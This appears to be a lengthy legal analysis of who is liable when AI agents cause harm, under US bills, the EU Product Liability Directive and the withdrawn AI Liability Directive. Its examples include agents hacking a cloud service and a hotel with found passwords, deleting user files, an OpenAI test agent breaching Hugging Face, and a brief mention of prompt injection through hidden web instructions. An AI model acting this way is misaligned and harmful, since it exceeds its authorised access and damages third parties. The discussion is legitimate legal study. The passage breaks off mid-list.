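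The bill is unlikely to pass. Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, says the bill has been introduced, while Hawley's release, carried by Targeted News Service, only announces it. Either way, it lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

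Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released her own draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (CLAIM Act), on 7 October. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Grande (2026) adds in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that they would sue for damages. The CLAIM Act therefore focuses on compensating victims, whereas prosecution is a large part of the senators' plan. Trahan's release calls it a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill, so it has even less legal weight than the senators' bill.

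### Alice's class and Ana's hotel

The Hugging Face breach happened during a hacking test, but most agents run errands. In an example that IMDA's working group published in May 2026, an assistant hacked a cloud service that was down for maintenance to sign its user, Alice, up for a class.

Singapore's anti-hacking law, the Computer Misuse Act, does not cover anyone here. It punishes a person who knowingly causes a computer to perform a function for the purpose of gaining unauthorised access. Alice's purpose was to join a class, and the provider's was to sell an assistant. The cloud company could show that something like a crime had occurred, but it could not identify an offender.

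Since 2007, Singapore's courts have applied the same negligence test to financial loss as to physical damage, considering foreseeability, the closeness of the parties and public policy. This removes an obstacle that Hugging Face or Ana's hotel might face elsewhere. A claimant would still have to show closeness, which the group doubted, but a duty narrower than one to the whole world seems possible. If the provider designed its assistant to connect to that cloud service, it had this company in mind when it built the product, and a court could limit the duty to such services.

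The cloud company would then need to identify something a careful provider would have done differently. An assistant that encounters a maintenance notice could report back to Alice and wait. A provider that never tested how its agent behaves when a service is unavailable may well have been careless. If the provider had tested this and the agent had always waited, the claim would probably fail.

The group's members also disagreed about whether hacking was a foreseeable result of an errand. They published two months before the Hugging Face breach, and the sceptics' view would be harder to defend now. In its account of the attack, OpenAI warns that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". However, its agents were being tested on hacking with their filters off, so the incident is weaker evidence about an assistant that books classes.

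| | Hugging Face | Alice's cloud company | Ana's hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | A hacking test set by OpenAI | Sign up for a class | Arrange a trip |
| Link between victim and task | None | It stored data the agent needed | Hotels are part of many trips |
| Was a break-in foreseeable? | Yes, at least if the isolation failed | Disputed | Arguably, if the agent could use passwords it found |
| Knowing access by a person? | Alleged, not proved | Hard to find | Hard to find |
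| Likeliest defendant in negligence | OpenAI | The assistant's provider | The agent's builder or the travel firm |

The hotel's case is somewhat stronger than the cloud company's on foreseeability. Ana's agent used a password it had found and did not need to find a flaw in a server. A builder can anticipate that an agent told to finish a task will try any credentials it can reach. The builder could simply bar the agent from logging in with passwords the user hasn't given it, and if it did not, the hotel would have a specific failure to complain of.

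The cloud company may be in a better position than the hotel because of contract law. It held Alice's details, so Alice or the assistant's provider may have accepted its terms of service, which might forbid unauthorised access regardless of intent. The hotel has no contract with anyone in the chain. Under the senators' bill, it could argue that the builder had reason to know its agent could hack, though a small builder that had bought its model from another company would dispute that.

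The hotel first has to find out whose agent came in. Even Hugging Face, which employs many AI engineers, learned whose agent it was only when OpenAI came forward.

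## Is the software behind an agent a product, and what follows if it is?

Strict liability would let Ana claim without proving carelessness, but only if the booking agent counts as a product. The European Union has had strict liability for defective products since 1985, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), number 2024/2853, settles that disagreement by listing software as a product.

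### What counts as a product

Article 4 of the directive defines a product as any movable item and expressly includes software. Recital 13, an explanatory paragraph that helps courts interpret the articles but does not bind them, mentions AI systems by name and treats the mode of supply as irrelevant. A program that runs in the cloud is therefore as much a product as one on a disk, and Ana's booking agent qualifies even though she never installed anything.

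EU product liability law does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who suffered a toxic reaction after following an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours. The column should have said minutes. The court held that, under the 1985 directive, the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Recital 13 of the 2024 directive also excludes the content of digital files. Kosmo's *Schluss mit dem 500-Euro-Selbstbehalt*, on Austria's draft law, says that a wrong chatbot answer is not enough for a claim.

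For an agent, the distinction is roughly between what it tells the user and what it does. If Ana's agent wrongly told her that she needed no visa, she would probably have to rely on the rules about false statements. Deleting her photos is different because, under recital 13, software can cause damage "through its execution". Some cases will be hard to classify because a language model acts by writing text. Even the command that deleted the photos was a line of text that a computer carried out.

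The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that its author develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Suppose a student writes a file-management tool in her spare time and posts it online, and the builder of Ana's agent includes it. If a fault in the tool destroys the photos, Ana can sue the builder but not the student, because only the builder put the tool on the market.

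The position of a company that gives away a large model is much less clear. Supplying a product for free can still be a commercial activity, and recital 14 treats software as commercial if it is supplied in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for wider purposes. A company that releases a model to attract customers to its paid cloud service may well be acting commercially. Its licence may also be too restrictive to count as open source, which the recital describes as software that anyone can run, study, change and share.

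### What makes an agent defective

Under Article 7 a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test concerns safety, not usefulness, so an agent is not defective merely because it books unpleasant hotels. The court considers what the public at large may expect, not what Ana personally expects. It looks at all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presented the product, its foreseeable uses and which other products it will work with.

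The public surely expects a booking agent to leave photo archives alone. But software built on a language model makes mistakes at some rate, and the directive does not specify whether a court should judge the single deletion or the agent as a whole. If the court judges only the deletion, almost any harmful mistake proves a defect. Otherwise, Ana has to show that such mistakes were too frequent or that the agent lacked a safeguard, such as asking before it deletes files. That inquiry closely resembles negligence, except that the builder's reasons for omitting the safeguard do not matter. Ana could not win merely by showing that a rival's agent always asks, because the existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect.

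A developer gains little by arguing that it did not expect an agent's behaviour. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The articles still require a defect, so the recital cannot make manufacturers liable for every unexpected harm, even though its literal wording would. California's section 1714.46 also stops a developer from blaming the AI, but the claimant there may still have to prove that the developer was careless.

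Article 7 also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. Suppose Ana often lets the agent clear out old downloads, and it stores a note that she doesn't mind deletions. Months later, it deletes her photos because of that note. The agent may have been harmless when she first used it, but a court can still find it defective because the builder set no limit on what it could learn to do.

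Warnings help the builder less than they helped the chatbot company in Hangzhou, because under recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Nor can the builder reduce what it owes by blaming an attacker. If hidden instructions on a web page trick the agent into deleting files, and the agent was less secure than the public is entitled to expect, the builder still owes Ana the full amount. Her own carelessness can reduce that amount, for example if she failed to install an update that would have prevented the loss.

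### Software that stays under the manufacturer's control

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. Article 11 withdraws this defence if the defect lies in software, including an update, that is still within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, either itself or through another company.

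The builder of a cloud-based agent keeps this ability until it shuts the agent down. If it switches to a new model in March and the agent starts deleting files in April, the builder cannot object that the agent worked well when Ana signed up. The directive does not require anyone to supply updates, but the builder can be liable for damage caused by the lack of an update that the agent needed to remain safe, such as a fix for a known security flaw.

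### Who in the chain can be sued

The agent's builder is the clearest defendant. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, and recital 13 includes software developers and AI system providers. The builder is also liable for a defective component it integrated into the agent, even if another company made it. Ana can therefore sue the builder without first finding out whether the fault lay in the agent's code or in the model.

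Under the directive, the model developer can be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. A component can be intangible, and it can be a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions, so it should not matter whether the builder downloaded the model or rents access to it online. But recital 13 refers to providers of AI systems, and the EU's AI Act distinguishes an AI system from the general-purpose model inside it. A developer could argue that a model on its own is only an ingredient and not yet a product. That argument seems weak, because the directive counts even raw materials as products.

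It is harder to say when a general-purpose model is defective. Its developer has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the finished agent, and would point out that the builder never added a confirmation step. That argument would be strong if the model had followed a vague instruction to free up space, but weak if it had deleted files despite the builder's instruction never to do so.

The travel firm's liability depends largely on branding. A company that puts its own name or trademark on a product presents itself as the manufacturer and is liable as one, even if it wrote none of the code. If the firm offers the agent under the builder's name, it is probably a *distributor*. Ana can then ask it to identify either a liable company established in the EU or its own supplier. If it does not do so within a month, it becomes liable. The same rule applies to some online platforms if they lead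 consumers to think they supplied the product themselves.

The firm also becomes a manufacturer if it makes a *substantial modification* outside the builder's control. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, the modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the builder's risk assessment did not foresee, and must create a hazard or make one worse. Giving a flight-search agent the ability to delete files would probably qualify, but translating its menus into Spanish would not. If the builder had consented to the file-deletion change, the agent would remain within the builder's control and the builder would stay liable for it.

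A business that only uses somebody else's agent in its back office fits none of these categories, so its customers would have to rely on contract or a fault-based claim. But a business that develops an agent for its own use is a manufacturer.

If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, Ana can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's *authorised representative*, a person in the EU with a written mandate to act for it. These roles are hard to apply to software. If an American company runs an agent on its own servers and sells access directly to consumers in Spain, for example, it is unclear who the importer is. There may be a representative, because the AI Act requires many non-EU developers of general-purpose models to appoint one. Whether the representative must pay for damage caused by an agent built on the model will depend on whether the model counts as a defective component.

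If several companies are liable for the same damage, each owes Ana the whole amount. She could collect 900 euros from the builder, which could then try to recover a share from the model developer under national law. The companies cannot use a contract term to reduce what they owe her, but Article 12 lets a manufacturer waive its right to recover from a software supplier that is a small enterprise. EU law defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most 10 million euros.

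The directive makes some allowance for victims who cannot tell whose agent harmed them. The three-year period for suing begins only when the victim knows, or should know, which company is liable. A separate limit of ten years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear, runs from the product's release whether or not she has found out. (A substantial modification starts it again.)

### Which losses qualify

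Only natural persons can claim, meaning human beings as opposed to companies. The list of losses is closed.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, unless the owner used it exclusively for work; the defective product itself is also excluded |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless the owner used the data for work, even in part |
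| Pure economic loss | No |
| Leaked data and other breaches of privacy | No, though data-protection law may help |
| Discrimination | No |

Ana's claim for her lost photos is the most promising of her three. The 1985 rules did not mention data and left the first 500 euros of property damage uncompensated. The new directive has no such threshold, so if the agent is defective and a specialist charges 450 euros to restore the archive, she can claim the full amount. If she has a free backup, she has suffered no material loss and gets no compensation for the photos.

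The hardest case is when the photos are gone for good. There may be no bill for restoring them, and family pictures have almost no market value. Ana's loss is sentimental, and the directive covers non-material losses only as far as national law does. Inside Privacy, the blog of the law firm Covington, reports that the German draft followed that country's general civil law on this point. German law normally awards money for non-material harm only in certain cases, such as bodily injury. Ana might therefore recover less if nobody can restore the photos than if a specialist can.

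Her claim could also suffer if she ever sold any of them. A laptop used for both work and private life would be covered, but recital 22 excludes data that its owner used for work, "even if not exclusively so". Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes the exclusion as limited to data used only for work, which is more generous to claimants than the text. The stricter rule for data is meant to prevent too many lawsuits. For a freelancer who keeps everything in one folder, it could exclude most of what an agent might destroy.

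The 600-euro ticket does not qualify because it is a pure economic loss. Ana will need to rely on her contract claim against the travel firm, which the directive does not affect.

If a company owns the hotel, it cannot recover anything under the directive, whatever the agent did to its systems. A sole trader could sue in her own name, but not for damage to her booking system or customer records, because these are professional property and data. If the agent erased private files that a guest had stored with the hotel, the guest could sue the agent's manufacturer, because a claimant need not have bought or used the product. If the agent only copied the guest's passport scan, she would have to rely on data-protection law.

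The directive's list of compensable harms omits many that agents are likely to cause, such as bad purchases and business interruption. The directive was designed for products that injure people or break things, and its only significant adjustment for software is to cover lost data. It may also not cover harm done by agents that escape from testing. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the EU market nor put it into service, which means first using it commercially in the EU. A developer whose unreleased test agent broke out of a laboratory in California and wiped somebody's photos in Madrid could probably rely on this defence.

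### Defects that nobody could have found

A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is called the *development risk defence*. The test is objective because it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, even if the manufacturer had never heard of it. In a 1997 case about the old directive, an adviser to the Court of Justice illustrated the limits of accessibility with the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a study in Chinese in a local journal that never leaves the region. A European manufacturer would not have to know about that study.

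The defence could appeal to AI companies because nobody can fully predict what a language model will do. But the company must show that the defect was undiscoverable, not just that the particular accident was unpredictable. The builder of Ana's agent may have had no way to foresee that her request would lead to the deletion, but it could have discovered the weakness if researchers already knew that agents told to free up space sometimes delete the wrong files.

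Under recital 52, the relevant knowledge is what was available while the product remained within the manufacturer's control. For a cloud-based agent this period has no fixed end. A flaw that no one could have found in January may be public knowledge by June, and a builder that keeps the agent running until then will find it hard to use the defence.

Article 18 allows member states to exclude the defence. They can keep an existing exclusion if they notify the Commission by the deadline, or introduce a new one for particular kinds of product if it is proportionate and serves a public interest. Finland will keep its longstanding exclusion, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If Finnish law governed Ana's claim, the builder would have to pay even if the best researchers in the world could not have found the defect.

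### Which agents, from when, and in which countries

As published in 2024, the directive applied to products that companies placed on the market or put into service "after 9 December 2026". It repealed the old directive from 9 December but kept it for products released before that day. Neither directive would have covered a product released on 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), dated 7 May, closed this gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026". The IMDA paper and several law firms' summaries still give the uncorrected date.

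Older products stay under the 1985 rules, and the two regimes will coexist for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). For agents, the overlap may be much shorter in practice, because Recital 40 treats a substantially modified product as newly released, including when the modification comes from an update or from an AI system's continuous learning. Suppose a company released a chatbot in October 2026 that could only recommend flights, and an update the following January lets it spend money and manage files. The updated chatbot is probably a new product, covered by the new rules. A minor bug fix would not have this effect.

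Four states had completed their laws by early December, according to the sources that track them. Hungary's parliament acted a year ago, and Lithuania and Croatia followed in the summer of 2026. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its act on 27 October. Others may have finished during the autumn, since Reed Smith found in late summer that the Dutch and Slovak bills were already before parliament.

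Several states will almost certainly miss the deadline. Austria's government closed its consultation on 12 November but had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky, a software maker about to release his first app (*Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Ireland's enterprise department has indicated that it will meet the deadline but had published no draft, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In late summer, Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Spain, Portugal, Greece, Malta or Luxembourg.

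The directive allows few national differences, but some that matter for software have appeared besides Finland's stricter rule on undiscoverable defects. Inside Privacy notes that the German and Slovak drafts omitted Article 12's protection for small software suppliers. Germany's government thought ordinary contract law already let the companies agree on a waiver. The German act presumably omits the protection too, because parliament changed only the provision on disclosing evidence. Denmark's draft adds a fault-based claim against distributors, who must prove that they were not careless. That would give Ana, if she lived in Denmark, a claim against the travel firm even if the firm promptly named the builder.

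Most of the United Kingdom is outside the directive. Northern Ireland has to implement it under its special trade arrangements with the EU, but Eversheds Sutherland reported no significant progress there as of September. The Law Commission proposed on 8 October to treat software and AI systems as products in the rest of the country too. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date of the Commission's final report, so the UKJT's doubts about whether pure software counts as goods will matter for some time.

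### The American question

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have traditionally thought of a product as something tangible. The leading ruling on an AI application concerns the chatbot app Character.AI. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with the app's characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google.

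In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando refused to dismiss most of the claims. She treated the app as a product where the alleged harm came from its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not where it came from ideas and expressions within the app. Her distinction is close to the EU's separation of software from information. She also let Garcia pursue Google as a component manufacturer because it had allegedly helped integrate its language models into the app. A model developer could face the same kind of claim.

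The ruling decided only that the claims could go ahead, assuming the allegations were true. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, without disclosing the terms. No jury therefore considered whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

Other courts have disagreed over similar questions about social media. In 2023 a federal judge in California handling hundreds of claims about young people's addiction asked whether each feature, such as parental controls or age checks, resembled a tangible product. A state judge hearing parallel claims rejected strict product liability but let the plaintiffs proceed in negligence. In July 2025 a divided New York appeals court dismissed claims that recommendation algorithms helped radicalise the gunman in a mass shooting in Buffalo. It relied mainly on the federal statute that protects platforms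 from liability for what their users post. No American appeals court appears to have decided whether an AI application is a product.

An agent would fit Conway's approach better than a chatbot does, because a builder can hardly argue that deleting a folder expresses an idea, whereas Character Technologies could argue that its bot's messages were speech. But strict product liability in American courts generally excludes pure economic loss too, so it would not cover Ana's ticket. She would also have to persuade the court that digital photos are property that the agent could damage.

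The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products by statute and let people sue developers in federal court on grounds such as defective design and failure to warn. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. As introduced, the bill also counts financial injury as harm, so it could cover losses that the EU directive leaves out, such as Ana's ticket. It does not appear to have passed either chamber, and it faces the same January deadline as Hawley's bill on hacking by agents.

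### Does strict liability suit general-purpose software?

Critics of these rules can point out that strict liability developed around mass-produced goods. If one bottle in a million explodes because of a flaw in the glass, the manufacturer can estimate the rate and add the cost to the price of every bottle. Every copy of a piece of software is the same, so any defect is in the design. Judging a design means asking whether a better one was reasonably available, which brings back much of the negligence inquiry that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

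The objection is strongest for the developer of a general-purpose model. A kettle maker knows what people do with kettles, but a model developer sells something that thousands of companies will build into products the developer has never seen, with tools it did not choose. It cannot easily estimate the damage or set a price to cover it. A developer that fears unlimited claims might restrict what its model can do or keep it out of Europe, and users who would never have been harmed would lose out.

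The reply is that somebody bears the loss in any case, and Ana is less able to bear it than the companies are. She can't test the agent or change its design, and she sees only her own accident. The builder sees failures across all its customers and can fix them with one update, whereas a bottle maker can't fix bottles it has already sold. The directive also limits the exposure that critics fear. It excludes business losses and most financial harm, measures safety against foreseeable use, and gives the component maker a defence when the fault lies in somebody else's design.

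This reply is convincing for the builder of Ana's agent, which chose a task for its software and decided what the software could access. It is less convincing for the model developer, because the directive does not define what safety the public may expect from a model with no particular purpose. The most plausible standard is a narrow one, requiring a model to follow clear restrictions from the company that builds on it and to resist well-known attacks. A developer can test for both without knowing anything about travel.

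## What was lost when the EU withdrew its AI Liability Directive?

The European Commission's plan for harm caused by AI combined strict liability for defective products with the *AI Liability Directive* (2022), which was meant for victims whose claims depend on somebody's carelessness. The directive, proposed on 28 September that year, would have helped any victim, including a company, to claim for any loss that national law compensates. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so that October.

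### Two aids to proving a claim

Under the proposal, each member state would have kept its own rules on what counts as fault, which losses deserve compensation and how convincing the evidence must be, and nobody would have gained a new ground for suing. The Commission was concerned that AI systems can be too opaque for victims to show how somebody's carelessness led to the harm. It chose a mild remedy because businesses had warned it against shifting the whole burden of proof to them.

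Article 3 dealt with evidence and covered only *high-risk* systems. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, defines this category, which includes software for screening job applicants and dispatching ambulances. A victim would first have had to ask the system's provider or deployer for the relevant records. If it refused and she could show that her claim was plausible, a court could have ordered disclosure even before she sued. The court would have limited the order to what she needed and protected trade secrets. If a defendant in a lawsuit disobeyed such an order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the records were meant to prove, though the defendant could have rebutted this presumption.

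Article 4 dealt with the causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did or failed to do. A court would have presumed this link on three conditions:

- The defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to prevent this kind of damage.
- The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output.
- The output had caused the damage.

The defendant could have rebutted this presumption too, for example by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where the court thought the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

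### A claim against an ambulance company

Suppose a private ambulance company uses an AI agent to rank emergency calls and dispatch its vehicles. The supplier has tested the agent in German and English and instructs customers to use it only for calls in those languages. The company uses it for every call. Ana has a heart attack and calls in Spanish. The agent ranks her call low, the ambulance takes 50 minutes, and her heart is permanently damaged. She sues the company for negligence.

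| What Ana has to establish | National fault law alone | With the proposal's aids |
|---|---|---|
| The company was careless | She proves it with whatever records national procedure lets her obtain | She can ask for a court order for the records, and the court presumes carelessness if the company disobeys |
| Its carelessness led to the low ranking | She proves it | The court presumes it if it is reasonably likely, and the company can disprove it |
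| The low ranking caused her injury | She proves it | She still proves it |

The proposal would have helped Ana most at the second step. Even if she learns that the company ignored the instructions, the company can reply that the agent might have ranked the same words just as low in German. To rebut this, she would need an expert and access to the agent. The proposal's recital 25 gives a similar example, in which a defendant fails to keep an AI system within its limits and the damage occurs outside them. A court could then consider it reasonably likely that the fault influenced the output.

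The company would have had to disprove the link, perhaps by replaying the call in German. If the agent ranked the German version equally low, that would be strong evidence that the language was not the problem. Ana might then have a better claim against the supplier for a defective product.

The company could also have avoided the presumption by showing that Ana had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. This would have given deployers of high-risk systems a reason to keep clear action logs and share them.

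The result changes if a human dispatcher sees the agent's ranking and decides to send the ambulance later, because Recital 15 excluded damage caused by a human decision when the AI had only given information or advice. Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), considers this a serious weakness because people often follow AI advice without checking it.

The proposal would have done much less about Ana's booking agent, which is not a high-risk system. The hotel could not have used Article 3 to get the agent's log, and it doesn't know whom to ask anyway. It also could not easily have used the presumption in Article 4 against Ana. That presumption would have applied to a private person only if she had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when she was required and able to do so.

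Mindy Duffourc, a private-law scholar, objects in Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* that the proposal ignored the more basic problem of finding a person or company at fault. In the ambulance case, the written instructions make fault easy to find. But if the supplier had set no language limits and the company had supervised the agent sensibly, Ana might find no careless act, and neither article would have supplied one.

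### How the proposal ended

According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, lawmakers suspended work on the proposal until they had adopted the AI Act. In July 2024 the European Commission circulated an updated text, *AI Liability Directive* (2024), which aligned the proposal with the final AI Act and renamed "users" as "deployers".

Governments had shown little enthusiasm for the directive. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes diplomats as indifferent, and some people wondered why the EU needed the proposal when it was already extending product liability to software. Members of the European Parliament disagreed about it. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that Kosma Złotowski, who was drafting the internal market committee's opinion, announced his "rejection of the text", and that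 the German liberal Svenja Hahn called it "profoundly unnecessary". The lead committee, legal affairs, still planned to vote in January 2026.

Without waiting for that vote, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February 2025. It gave the reason as "No foreseeable agreement" and promised to assess whether to table another proposal or choose a different approach. Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič told reporters that the proposals on the list were stuck, "at times for many years", LexisNexis reports. The AI liability proposal was less than two and a half years old, and lawmakers had deliberately put off work on it for much of that time.

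Some critics suspected American pressure. US Vice President JD Vance had criticised Europe's digital rules at an AI summit in Paris just as the Commission was finishing its programme. Euronews (2025) quoted one critic who blamed "global allies" as well as industry. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the directive, blamed industry lobbyists in an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

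The evidence for American influence is mainly the timing. LexisNexis reports that the proposal was added to the list at the last minute, after pressure from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, and as part of a drive to simplify EU rules. A late change is equally consistent with outside pressure and with an internal campaign for simpler rules. Frattone accepts that American opposition may have played a part, but points out that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The governments' indifference alone could explain the withdrawal.

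On 20 May 2025 the internal market committee rejected the proposal by 32 votes to 15 (Agence Europe, *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*). The European Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published the formal notice, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), on 6 October. Parliament could have challenged the decision in court, but on 3 December an overwhelming majority of its legal affairs committee declined to do so (Bertuzzi 2025, *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*).

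### What national law now decides

The revised Product Liability Directive does not cover pure economic loss, harm to companies, discrimination, or damage a deployer causes by carelessly using an agent that has no defect. If the ambulance company misused such an agent, for example, Ana would have to prove the company's fault under national law.

Discrimination differs from the other three gaps because separate EU laws already forbid much of it. Those laws also shift the burden of proof once a claimant has shown facts that suggest discrimination, but getting those facts can be hard. A German company twice turned down Galina Meister for a software job. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired somebody else, although a judge could take the company's silence into account. Hiring software is high-risk, so Article 3 might have given an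 applicant like her access to the system's records if her claim under national law was based on fault.

For the other claims, courts usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurs. A travel firm that sells across the EU could therefore face 27 sets of rules for the same careless act.

These rules can differ widely, as they do between France and Germany. Suppose the travel firm carelessly gives its booking agent too much freedom, and the agent blocks a hotel's reservation system for a weekend. The agent damages no equipment and deletes nothing, but the hotel loses 20,000 euros in bookings. If the hotel is in Strasbourg, it can rely on article 1240 of the French Civil Code, under which anyone whose fault causes damage to another must repair it. The article has no list of protected interests, so the hotel can claim its lost profit if it proves fault, causation and the amount.

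If the hotel is in Kehl, just across the Rhine, it has to start from section 823 of the German Civil Code. That section protects life, body, health, freedom, property and similar rights, and losing money does not by itself infringe any of them. The hotel could argue that the blocked system amounts to property damage, or that the firm broke a law meant to protect businesses like it, but it might well recover nothing.

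The withdrawn directive would not have removed this difference, because it left each country to decide which losses to compensate. It might have helped the hotel in Strasbourg prove causation, but in Kehl a presumption of causation would not help if the law does not compensate the loss. The lawyer Peter Craddock told IAPP that differences between national regimes do not usually lead to massive differences in outcome. That is more plausible for physical injuries, which both codes cover, than for the financial losses that agents can easily cause.

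### Too early or too weak?

The internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, and wanted to see first how the AI Act and the new product liability rules worked in practice. Hahn said many of the people she had consulted knew of no case that existing law would fail to cover. National fault law does give most victims somebody to sue, but the proposal was about whether they could prove their claims. Waiting for failed cases is also an unreliable test, because victims who cannot get the evidence may never sue.

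Duffourc sees the withdrawal as less of a loss. She thinks national courts can adapt their fault rules to AI, and that harmonisation may work better if it grows out of their experience. That approach avoids locking the whole EU into a poor rule, but early victims have to pay for the lawsuits that develop the law. Frattone concludes that victims lose more than businesses, because businesses would have needed advice on each country's law even if the directive had passed.

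Virkkunen defended the withdrawal by arguing that the directive would have led to fragmented national rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). But withdrawing it leaves the existing fragmentation in place. Her argument better supports an EU regulation, which applies directly without each state writing its own version.

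*Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (Hacker, 2024), a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, had already recommended replacing the proposed directive with a regulation on liability for software in general. Hacker also wanted the rules to cover general-purpose AI, and discussed combining fault-based with strict liability. He thought the Commission had not properly weighed the costs and benefits of strict liability before choosing its milder option.

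A second study for the committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), favoured strict liability for high-risk systems. Bertolini considered withdrawal a bad option, because he expected member states to fill the gap with conflicting laws, but he judged that keeping the proposal unchanged would be worse. In that case, he expected courts to go back to familiar national rules while the weak directive stood in the way of a better law.

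Under Bertolini's preferred rule, victims would claim against a single *operator*, whoever controls the AI system and profits from its use. The ambulance company would have to pay Ana even without proof that it had been careless, and could then try to recover the money from the supplier. Ana would no longer need the company's records to show what it had done wrong, so most of the need for Articles 3 and 4 would disappear.

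Frattone doubts that strict liability would be fair to every business that uses a high-risk system, since many have no technical expertise. A small ambulance company can follow every instruction and still be unable to detect a flaw in the agent. But the company chose to use the agent and can insure against the risk, whereas Ana had no say in how it handled her call. Bertolini limits his rule to high-risk systems, so it would not help with Ana's booking agent, though Hacker's broader software regulation could cover that agent.

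The withdrawal also cancelled a review of whether some AI operators should face strict liability and whether they needed insurance. The Commission would have had to report five years after the deadline for national laws, or in about 2031 if the EU had adopted the directive in 2024. The Commission does not appear to have proposed a successor by 5 December 2026, and the Parliament's page on the file lists none.

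## What happens in court when the records are missing?

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have let some victims obtain a company's records before suing. The disclosure rule in the revised Product Liability Directive covers every product, not just high-risk AI, but Ana can use it only after she has sued.

Article 9 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) contains the rule, and Article 10 sets out what happens if a defendant ignores it. Suppose the builder released Ana's booking agent in January 2027, so the new law applies, and she sues the builder for the 450 euros it costs to restore her photo archive.

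### Getting the evidence

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant. Ana has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. She can easily prove the damage with an empty folder and a specialist's bill. The defect and the causal link depend on events inside a system she can't inspect.

Under Article 9, Ana must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. She could probably do this with screenshots of her request, the permission that let the agent delete files and a backup notice showing that the archive was intact an hour earlier. The builder must then disclose the relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as is necessary and proportionate. That should cover the action log of her session and perhaps reports of similar deletions, but not every customer's records. If the builder shows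 that it needs evidence from Ana to defend itself, such as her computer's record of disk errors, she must disclose that too.

The raw log of one evening may run to thousands of lines, so a court can order the builder to present it in a form Ana can understand. Recital 42 of the European Union's directive also covers documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying its existing evidence. A judge could ask for a readable timeline of the evening, but the builder cannot include a step that its system never recorded.

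The builder may object that the log would reveal trade secrets, such as the standing instructions the builder gives the agent. The court must consider that interest, but it can protect the secrets without withholding the whole log. It can limit who sees the documents, and might let Ana's technical expert read the instructions but not Ana herself. It can also restrict attendance at hearings or release redacted copies.

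English and Irish courts have long required extensive disclosure, but many EU states had very limited rules on it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The directive still leaves some matters to national law, including disclosure before a lawsuit and by third parties. Those national rules could matter if the model developer holds the log and Ana has sued only the builder. She could also sue the developer as the maker of a defective component, but she would need a plausible claim against it.

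### When the court presumes a defect

A court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9.
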